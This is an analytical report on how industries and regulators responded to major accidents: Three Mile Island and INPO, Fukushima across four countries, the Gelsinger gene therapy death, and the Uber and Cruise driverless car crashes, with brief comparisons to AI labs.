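Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee to coordinate their response. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) notes that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of that year. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. It sent teams to inspect each plant, rated what they found, accredited training programmes and told every member about faults discovered at the others.

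The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the utilities' dependence on one another's safety. A mistake by one company in Pennsylvania had stopped licensing across the country, and another might have closed every company's reactors. Lenders and voters did not distinguish well-run plants from bad ones, so a good operator had a strong interest in how other companies ran theirs. The executives also wanted to keep the government out. Walker found that they worried about the NRC's new interest in how companies managed their plants, and hoped that policing themselves would leave the agency less to do.

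Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes a blog on nuclear power, puts more weight on liability law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help pay for damage from an accident at another company's plant if the costs exceed that plant's own insurance. Devanney argues that this made the utilities each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insured. The difficulty of getting insured helps explain why no utility left INPO. The argument from shared liability is weaker, because in 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of a forced shutdown.

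INPO had no legal power to close a plant, so it relied on shame. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each of their plants had scored. The public never saw the ratings, which made it easier for companies to be candid with inspectors. Utilities also risked little by being open with each other, since most had a monopoly in their own area. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, so they would risk more by being as open.

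Shaming by peers worked best when the government backed it. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner's board until it replaced the company's top management. Rees considers INPO a striking success but thinks it depended on the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers could expect harsher treatment from the regulator.

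The best statistical evidence that plants became safer comes from David and colleagues. They studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and estimated the risk that a running reactor would shut down unexpectedly. Most such shutdowns start with an equipment failure or operator error, and a sudden stop puts a dangerous strain on the machinery. Compared with 1976–79, the risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91.

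Reactors tend to run better as their staff gain experience, but those gains usually shrink over time, and here they grew. The improvement was also concentrated at the plants where inspectors had most reason to demand it. Twelve of the 15 plants with the worst records before the accident improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the best. The reforms therefore plausibly helped, but this evidence doesn't establish whether INPO or the NRC was responsible, since both were trying to reduce the same shutdowns at the same time.

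More awkwardly, the measure can miss a dangerous fault, because a plant can run smoothly for years until something triggers it. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of unplanned shutdown in the sample was the other one at Three Mile Island, which had the same flaw in its valve.

Critics doubt that oversight improved as much as the industry and the NRC believe. The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress attacked the stricter regulation in the 1990s. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a near miss in 1977 had been ignored, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. The overall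 record is still good, as no American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

INPO also helped the utilities make money, though not at first. American reactors produced 64.5% of their maximum possible output in 1978, then stayed below 60% from 1979 to 1987 as owners shut them down for repairs and changes. The figure passed 70% in 1991 and has been around 90% since the early 2000s. Once safer operation was also more profitable, companies had less reason to abandon the reforms.

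### Four countries after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the sea wall of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The flood cut off the power that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the plant, but more than 2,000 people from the surrounding prefecture died from the hardships of evacuation and displacement.

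Germany reacted fastest to Fukushima. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors to close for three months. In June 2011, parliament voted to keep these shut, along with an eighth that was already out of service, and to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The government let the last three run until April 2023 after Russia cut gas supplies to Germany.

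How much Fukushima changed Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on the baseline. A 2002 law passed by an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens would have closed the last reactors around the time they actually closed. Merkel's coalition extended their lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, a few months before the accident. The accident shortened the reactors' lives by more than a decade relative to that extension, but relative to the 2002 law it closed eight reactors early and hardly changed the final date. The opposition had promised to repeal the extension, so it might not have survived a change of government even without Fukushima.

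Japan's 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and in 2010 the government planned to raise that to about half. No law closed them after the Fukushima accident, but reactors have to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and their owners could not get the political consent to restart them. The last one went offline in May 2012. Two ran again for about a year, but regular restarts began only in August 2015, after a new regulator had imposed stricter standards. By the end of 2024, operators had brought back 14 reactors. In 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible.

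France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them running and ordered extra backup equipment and emergency teams. In 2015 its parliament voted to cut the nuclear share to half by 2025, but the government later postponed the target, and parliament abolished it in 2023. Britain changed even less. Its chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail operations, and within months of the accident the government confirmed eight sites for new plants. Arguments over money then delayed the first plant, Hinkley Point C, for years.

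Elsewhere, the accident often caused a delay. China stopped approving new plants in March 2011 and resumed in late 2012. Blandford and May observed in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that the worldwide trend towards more nuclear power continued after Fukushima, although much of that growth was in China.

### Why one accident had such different effects

The accident seems to have shifted opinion by a similar amount in Germany and France, so greater fear among Germans probably doesn't explain the countries' different responses. In March and April 2011, Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their view of nuclear energy and what they had thought before the accident. Support had fallen by about eight percentage points in both countries, from roughly a third to a quarter in Germany and from two thirds to a little under 60% in France. These changes are rough because people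 remember their old opinions badly. Most Germans had opposed nuclear power even before the accident.

Germany also had politicians ready to use the accident. The Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement and had already helped write one phase-out. Sixteen days after the tsunami, Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. In Britain, the Conservatives and Labour both wanted new reactors, so voters frightened by the accident had no large anti-nuclear party to support. This supports Kingdon's claim that an event mostly strengthens worries and plans that people already have.

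Dependence on nuclear power also mattered, though not in a simple way. France could not have closed its reactors quickly without blackouts, whereas Germany got under a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power and had plenty of coal. But Japan depended on reactors more than Germany did, and it lost the use of all of them within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. It managed by saving electricity and importing a lot of expensive gas.

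The Japanese case shows how much can depend on whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power have to act. A French reactor would run unless somebody closed it, while a Japanese one would stay shut unless the regulator, the government and, in practice, the local governor agreed to restart it. Japanese leaders who supported nuclear power could hold office for years without getting most of the fleet restarted. Japan had also suffered the accident, and many of its plants stand near earthquake faults, so its regulators had better technical reasons for caution than Germany's. Four countries are too few to measure how much each of these differences mattered.

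### How long opinion stayed moved

The measured fall in support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island varied widely between polls. Walker cites a *New York Times* and CBS survey in which approval of building more plants dropped from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. In Harris polls it fell only from 57% in October 1978 to 52% just after the accident. The questions may have differed, and the first comparison also starts 15 months earlier. Part of its 23-point fall may have happened before the accident, as the national argument over nuclear power grew more bitter.

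Even then, 65% of Americans opposed closing all working reactors, according to an April 1979 Gallup poll. Support for new ones did not recover in the following years, and in May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 78% opposed building any more. By then Americans had also seen years of cost overruns, so Three Mile Island alone does not explain the later opposition.

Near the plant, trust in the authorities fell later than support for nuclear power did. In April 1979, 69% of local residents approved of how the government had managed the emergency, but a year later only 32% did. During that year they read transcripts of the NRC's confused private meetings, followed two damning inquiries and learned that the plant's owner wanted to release radioactive gas during the clean-up. Walker thinks these later events explain much of the loss of trust.

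British support for nuclear power recovered much faster after Fukushima. The polling company Ipsos MORI found that support for building new reactors to replace old ones fell from 47% in late 2010 to 36% in June 2011, then rose to 50% by December. In the United States, Gallup found 57% support for nuclear energy both a few days before the accident and a year later.

In Japan, support for nuclear power fell from 62% to 39% within weeks of the Fukushima accident, according to a Gallup International survey. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters until February 2023, when 51% were in favour. Fuel prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine the year before.

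German opinion turned against the nuclear exit at about the same time. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans said the exit was a mistake. The last three reactors closed that week, as the law required.

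## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually inside a disabled virus called a vector. When Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer in a University of Pennsylvania trial, died in September 1999, researchers had been testing the technique on people for ten years, and no treatment had reached the market. Stopping a trial rarely deprived patients of a treatment that was known to work, whereas shutting down nuclear reactors in 1979 would have removed a source of electricity that American homes and businesses depended on.

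### The trial

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency is a rare inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Babies with the complete form usually die. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, had a partial form and controlled it with drugs and a low-protein diet, but in December 1998 he had fallen into a coma and needed a ventilator.

Gelsinger joined the trial to help other people. It was a Phase I study, which looks for a safe dose, and the researchers did not expect it to improve any participant's health. Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case* that Gelsinger took unpaid leave from his job and told his father that at worst he might die and "maybe help doctors figure out a way to save sick babies". His father, Paul, got the impression from one of the researchers that the treatment was already working in people.

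The researchers had planned to test the vector on dying newborns. They chose adults with mild disease instead, partly because adults could give better consent than the parents of a dying child and because side effects are hard to spot in a baby who is already dying. But this put people who were fairly well at risk. Some members of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed such trials for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), objected in 1995. The committee still approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

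The 18 participants received the viral vector in six groups, and the last group's dose was 300 times the first group's. On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger became the second person to get the highest dose, through a tube into the artery that feeds the liver. The first person to get that dose had only passing side effects. Gelsinger became jaundiced and confused within a day, as his immune system reacted violently to the virus. His organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

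### What the regulator found

The FDA, the federal drug regulator, set out its case against James Wilson in its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). Wilson ran the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial. He disputed many of the charges but conceded that the consent form had left out information it should have included.

According to the FDA, Gelsinger should not have received the vector when he did. The trial's rules set a limit of 70 micromoles for ammonia in the blood. The FDA's notice does not show patients' names, but it describes a man whose level was 114 three days before his infusion and 91 the day before. Steinbrook confirms that Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify. Wilson had also agreed that a man would only be the third person treated at each dose, since men with the disorder may be more fragile, but Gelsinger was the second person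 treated at his dose.

The rules also required the researchers to halt the trial if anyone had a severe ("Grade III") reaction. Several earlier participants had such reactions, mostly raised liver enzymes, but the trial continued. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's death, Wilson told the university's ethics board that there had been no serious adverse effects, but the FDA counted six people with severe reactions since his previous report.

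Participants never learned that a monkey given the vector in October 1998 had developed a dangerous clotting disorder, or that researchers had put down two others after giving them related vectors. That was a serious omission, but the monkey results did not clearly predict what happened to Gelsinger. Monkeys fell gravely ill at about 15 times his dose, adjusted for body weight, but had only minor liver damage at his dose.

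Much of the public anger was about money, though the FDA's notice contains no finding on it. Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, the university owned 3.2%, and the company gave his institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form disclosed these interests in one sentence, without amounts. Steinbrook found no evidence that the interests contributed to Gelsinger's death, but argues that neither Wilson nor the university could ever convincingly answer the charge that they had.

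### From one trial to the whole field

The FDA put the trial on hold, and the death became national news when the *Washington Post* reported it on 29 September. On 21 January 2000, after an inspection, the agency suspended all eight of the institute's trials, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. The university at first hoped to restart them, but announced in May that the institute would no longer test anything on people. The institute closed in 2002.

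The vector given to Gelsinger was based on an adenovirus, a common cause of colds. About a quarter of the 372 trials registered with the NIH also used adenovirus vectors, and the agency asked everyone using them for safety data. Patterson (2000), testifying to the Senate for the NIH, said that a working group had examined more than 70 trials with over 1,200 participants and recommended that such research continue "with greater caution".

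The NIH also received nearly 700 reports of adverse events once it reminded researchers that they had to send them. Most of the events came from the patients' underlying illnesses, other drugs or known side effects such as fever. The researchers had mostly neglected to inform the NIH, which could cut off their funding, but they had reported the events on time to the FDA, which could stop their trials, according to Raub (2000), who testified for the health department in May. The late reports therefore don't suggest a huge cover-up.

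The FDA stepped up its inspections elsewhere. It sent a warning letter to a heart researcher at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston for enrolling ineligible patients and departing from the approved plan. It also halted work at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, after a test suggested that a cancer treatment given to about 20 children might contain HIV and hepatitis C. The FDA's own tests detected neither virus, but its inspectors found that St. Jude had not tested its stock properly.

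At a Senate hearing on 2 February, Senator Bill Frist called the system for protecting patients a "multisystem failure", and Paul Gelsinger testified that he had been "misled", as California Healthline reported in *GENE THERAPY*. In March, the NIH's advisory committee still rejected a temporary moratorium on trials with viral vectors. Patients and their organisations had joined the biotechnology industry in opposing a moratorium, according to the trade association BIO (2000).

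The agencies quickly introduced new rules where they could act alone. From March 2000, anyone running a gene therapy trial had to send the FDA a plan for monitoring it. In May, Donna Shalala, the health secretary, announced compulsory training for researchers and closer checks on consent in all medical research. Some of this was already under way before Gelsinger died. The department's inspector general had been warning that ethics boards were overworked, and in June 1999 NIH advisers had recommended a stronger office to protect research subjects, which Shalala created in 2000.

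Congress did much less. The Clinton administration asked for a law that would let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations. By 2007, according to Steinbrook, Congress had passed no law to better protect research subjects. Kingdon's theory predicts roughly this outcome when a reform needs a new statute and reaches Congress only after the event.

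The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum. A separate federal case over false statements ended in a settlement in February 2005. The university paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the other researchers worked, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor a trial for five years, and two colleagues accepted lighter restrictions. None of them admitted wrongdoing, according to the Justice Department's release in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The university's payment was about an eighth of what Genovo had been giving the institute each year. The university may have spent more on hiring staff to support its ethics boards. That staff grew from 5 to 23 people between 1998 and 2005.

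### How much research slowed down

The best figures on gene therapy activity come from a worldwide database of trials, which Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues (2004) describe in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*.

| Year | New trials approved |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 51 |
| 1997 | 79 |
| 1998 | 64 |
| 1999 | 113 |
| 2000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 96 |
| 2002 | 76 |
| 2003 | 53 |

Approvals fell by 17% in the year after Gelsinger's death, but from an unusually high level. There were still more approvals in both 2000 and 2001 than in any year before 1999. They fell more steeply in 2002 and 2003, when other causes had also appeared. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) uses a later version of the database, in which annual approvals did not pass their 1999 level until 2008.

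It is harder to tell how far investors withdrew. In August 2000, less than a year after the death, the Seattle company Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo with its own shares, and Wilson's portion was worth about $13.5 million. The shares then plummeted, but the Nasdaq index, which includes many biotechnology companies, also lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Gene therapy companies would have struggled to raise money in those years even if Gelsinger had lived.

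### The leukaemia cases

A later cause was a different kind of accident. In 2000, French doctors reported that they had successfully treated children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or "bubble baby syndrome", who are born with almost no immune defences. It was the first time gene therapy had clearly worked. The doctors removed stem cells from the children's bone marrow, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and put the cells back.

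A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes, so the correction is passed on when the cell divides. In some cells, the new gene landed beside a gene called LMO2 and switched it on, which can cause cancer. Two of the ten French children had developed leukaemia by the end of 2002. Five of the 20 children in the French trial and a similar British one eventually developed the disease, two to six years after treatment, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*, and one of them died.

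*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* recounts that in January 2003 the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, then eased the ban in April. That was quick for such a frightening side effect, but these children had a deadly disease and the treatment had helped most of them. Gelsinger, by contrast, had been fairly well and did not stand to benefit from the vector.

People often treat the two accidents as one when they explain why gene therapy slowed down. The leukaemia cases probably explain more of the low figure for 2003, since they happened shortly before and involved retroviruses, then the most common vector. They cannot explain all of the fall in 2002, because the first case appeared only in August of that year.

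### A different virus

*The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* reports that after Gelsinger's death, researchers who wanted to treat inherited liver disease largely lost interest in the kind of adenovirus he had received. Many turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which, despite its name, is a different and much smaller virus. AAV causes no known disease and usually provokes a milder immune reaction. The gene it carries can keep working for years in cells that rarely divide.

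The switch from adenoviruses to AAV might well have happened without Gelsinger's death. Animal studies had already shown that adenoviruses could be toxic and that their effect soon wore off, and other groups were working on AAV before 1999. Wilson said in February 2005 that he had spent the previous few years designing new vectors. In 2004 his laboratory described AAV9, the type of AAV that carries the gene in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

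The field as a whole kept using adenoviruses. The database listed 240 adenovirus trials in January 2004 and 517 by the end of 2015, while the number of AAV trials rose from 19 to 155. Researchers had therefore started about twice as many new trials with adenoviruses as with AAV. Many of the new adenovirus trials were for cancer, where a strong immune reaction can be useful. The first gene therapy approved for sale in any country was Gendicine, an adenovirus treatment for head and neck cancers that China approved in 2003.

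Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012 as an AAV treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Its maker let the licence lapse in 2017 because of the cost of production and further trials, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*. The FDA approved a modified herpes virus for melanoma in 2015, then Kymriah for leukaemia and an AAV treatment for inherited blindness in 2017. Researchers were still working on an AAV treatment for OTC deficiency in 2023 (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency*). AAV also has dangers at high doses. Four boys died in 2020 and 2021 after receiving it in a trial for a muscle disease.

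### Stopped, delayed or redirected

Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) gives the popular account in its title. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* makes the stronger claim that the death and the leukaemia cases brought development "to a halt". But regulators approved 319 new trials in the four years after 1999, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. Annual approvals did take roughly a decade to pass their old peak, which fits the Live Science title.

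Gelsinger's death may have delayed the first approvals by a few years at most, rather than ten, because researchers would have had to find better vectors anyway. In 1995 an NIH panel had already found shortcomings in every existing vector, and by February 2000 only three of the 372 registered trials had reached Phase III, the large tests of whether a treatment works. The death ended most human research at one leading institute and sped up the move away from adenoviruses in the liver. It probably also made trials everywhere slower and more expensive.

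The extra oversight lasted longer than the dip in approvals. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the NIH confined its public reviews to exceptional trials in 2016, when about 1% qualified, and ended them in 2019. By then gene therapy was less of a novelty. The FDA still has to authorise every trial.

### Why one death had so much effect

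The FDA's existing powers mattered most. Nobody could legally start a gene therapy trial without its permission, and it could suspend one at any time, so it needed no new law to close Wilson's trials or inspect other researchers'. The NIH could also reach most of the field, because it funded many of the researchers and had a list of the trials. In 2026, no American agency had a power comparable to the FDA's to halt the training of an AI model.

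The circumstances of Gelsinger's death mattered too. In June 1999 another medical centre suspended a gene therapy trial after three of its first six participants died and a seventh became seriously ill. The NIH did not hear about this until after Gelsinger's death, and the trial never became nearly as famous. Its patients had terminal cancer, which could easily have caused their deaths. Gelsinger was young and fairly healthy, and his own doctors immediately told the NIH that the treatment had killed him. This fits Elmore's argument that an incident with an unclear cause changes little, even if it hurts more people.

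The FDA had the power to halt trials, but this did not prevent Gelsinger's death. The agency had approved the trial and had asked the researchers to deliver the vector directly into the liver's artery, a change that nobody reported to the NIH's advisory committee. Wilson's team was slow to tell the FDA about severe reactions. But the agency did learn of one, in the fourth of the six groups, and required the researchers to treat one more person at that dose.

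## Driverless cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents

Two American companies have given up driverless taxis after one of their cars killed or badly injured a pedestrian. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber disposed of the unit that had built it in December 2020. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding robotaxis 14 months later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, competed with both and kept going. In September 2026 it completed more than 1.5 million rides in California alone.

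### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, investigated the collision for 20 months. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

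The software detected the imminent crash too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, leaving that to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

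The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees and no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one to run more cars. Managers seldom checked the cameras that filmed the operators, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber had warning of this failure but treated it as a series of isolated lapses, as the nuclear industry did after the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977.

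Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor, who had courted the company in 2016, suspended its right to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December, after a nine-month pause, with Volvo's automatic braking switched back on and new software that accounted for jaywalkers and braked even when it could only make a crash less severe. But in November 2019 Uber was still confining its cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash.

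The death did not deter investors for long. In April 2019 Toyota and two other companies agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Then the pandemic cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides while the company was promising shareholders a profit. In December 2020 Uber gave the unit and $400 million in cash to Aurora, a start-up, in return for about a quarter of Aurora's shares. Press reports put the unit's value in that deal at about $4 billion. Uber's losses explain the timing of the sale better than the accident does, though Uber might have been more reluctant to sell if the unit's cars had not spent most of the previous two years on a one-mile loop.

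Few rules changed. The NTSB recommended requiring companies to submit a safety assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, before testing on public roads, but NHTSA left these assessments voluntary. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A bill that would have let companies sell large numbers of driverless cars without meeting existing safety standards failed in the Senate at the end of 2018. The crash can't have helped it, but several senators had objected to the bill before Herzberg died.

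Arizona suspended only Uber. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia briefly paused their own road tests, but Waymo did not. Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its fleet, and that December it began charging passengers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg was killed.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise was on poor terms with some of its regulators before its accident. On 10 August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

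On the night of 2 October a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided her, but the car's software then failed. It classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of stopping where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

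By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found this in an investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services. Cruise's staff planned to play officials a 45-second video of the accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a shorter clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident.

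The California DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the accident. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. On 24 October, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced that the company's driverless permits were suspended immediately, with no set end date. In its order, the DMV objected that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

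This was a serious complaint because the DMV depends on companies to explain what their cars do. If a company leaves out the worst part of an accident, the regulator has to wonder what is missing from its other reports. The DMV also cited the performance of the cars themselves, so candour might not have saved the permits. Still, a full account on 3 October could plausibly have left Cruise with a software recall and a much shorter suspension. (OpenAI, by contrast, itself disclosed its models' part in the July 2026 break-in.)

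Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". But its clients were Cruise and GM. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the investigation covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

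Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, and recalled their software in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. Cruise said nine more people left in December because of its "deficient response", including leaders of its legal, government affairs and safety teams. It also laid off about 900 employees that month, roughly a quarter of its staff.

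### Why GM stopped paying

Cruise's fines and settlement were tiny compared with GM's investment in the company. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September. In November Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge that it had filed a false report. Its settlement with the injured woman was between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. Even at the higher figure, these payments total less than 0.2% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016.

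Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. It never carried the public in driverless cars again. It spent 2024 testing with human drivers on board in a few southern cities, while Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco, where Cruise was based.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money required and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM merged Cruise's technical staff with its own engineers, who were working on driver assistance for ordinary cars, and laid off about half of Cruise's remaining workforce in February 2025. The decision ended Cruise's robotaxi product, but GM redirected some of the technology to cars that people buy.

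GM might have given up on Cruise even without the accident. Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the accident, and in October of that year Ford and Volkswagen closed their own driverless-car company, Argo AI, which had not had a notorious accident. But GM had forecast that Cruise would bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was expanding into new cities in the summer of 2023. The accident and its handling probably made GM want to end losses that it had been willing to bear for years. They also help explain the stronger competition that GM cited, because they took Waymo's main American rival off the road.

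### The federal crash-reporting order

The false report in the criminal case was one that Cruise had to file with NHTSA under Standing General Order 2021-01. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021, using its existing power to demand information from companies. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use. Before the order, NHTSA had often learned about such crashes from the news.

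Herzberg's death was at most a distant cause of the order, which came more than three years later. By then, NHTSA was more concerned about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road.

The order helped in the Cruise case in two ways. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October 2023, after receiving two reports under the order about crashes involving Cruise cars and pedestrians. The order also obliged Cruise to give NHTSA the facts of the 2 October accident, which it did not have to volunteer to journalists. Because Cruise's reports at first left out the dragging, the government could punish the omission, whatever it thought of the driving.

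In December 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order, which Tesla disliked. The administration kept it but loosened it in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor crashes of driverless cars that cause $1,000 or less of property damage. They also don't have to report some crashes involving driver assistance, such as those where the only consequence is a tow. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore partly reflect the new thresholds.

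### Waymo's expansion

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. The business is less efficient than that number suggests, since its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

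Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the beginning of September, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, since the total depends on how cities are divided, and noted that Waymo keeps its fleet size secret. In mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company made that expansion within about a week later that month.

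Waymo benefited from regulators licensing each driverless-car company separately. California's DMV suspended only Cruise, so Waymo lost nothing and gained customers in San Francisco. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences to any utility, and the utilities responded by inspecting each other. Investors also seem to have treated Cruise's failure as specific to Cruise. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. It had begun as a Google project in 2009 and was still losing money, so a company with a poorer parent might not have lasted long enough to benefit.

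Waymo has had accidents too. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Because the Waymo was stationary, the crash is weak evidence about its driving. Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but the local school district reported that some cars still passed stopped buses after an update.

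On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB said the child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. It opened an investigation, and NHTSA opened its own on 28 January. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that it had contacted NHTSA the same day. The company kept operating. It had been more open than Cruise, but the child was also far less badly hurt than the woman in San Francisco, so the comparison can't show how much Waymo's openness mattered.

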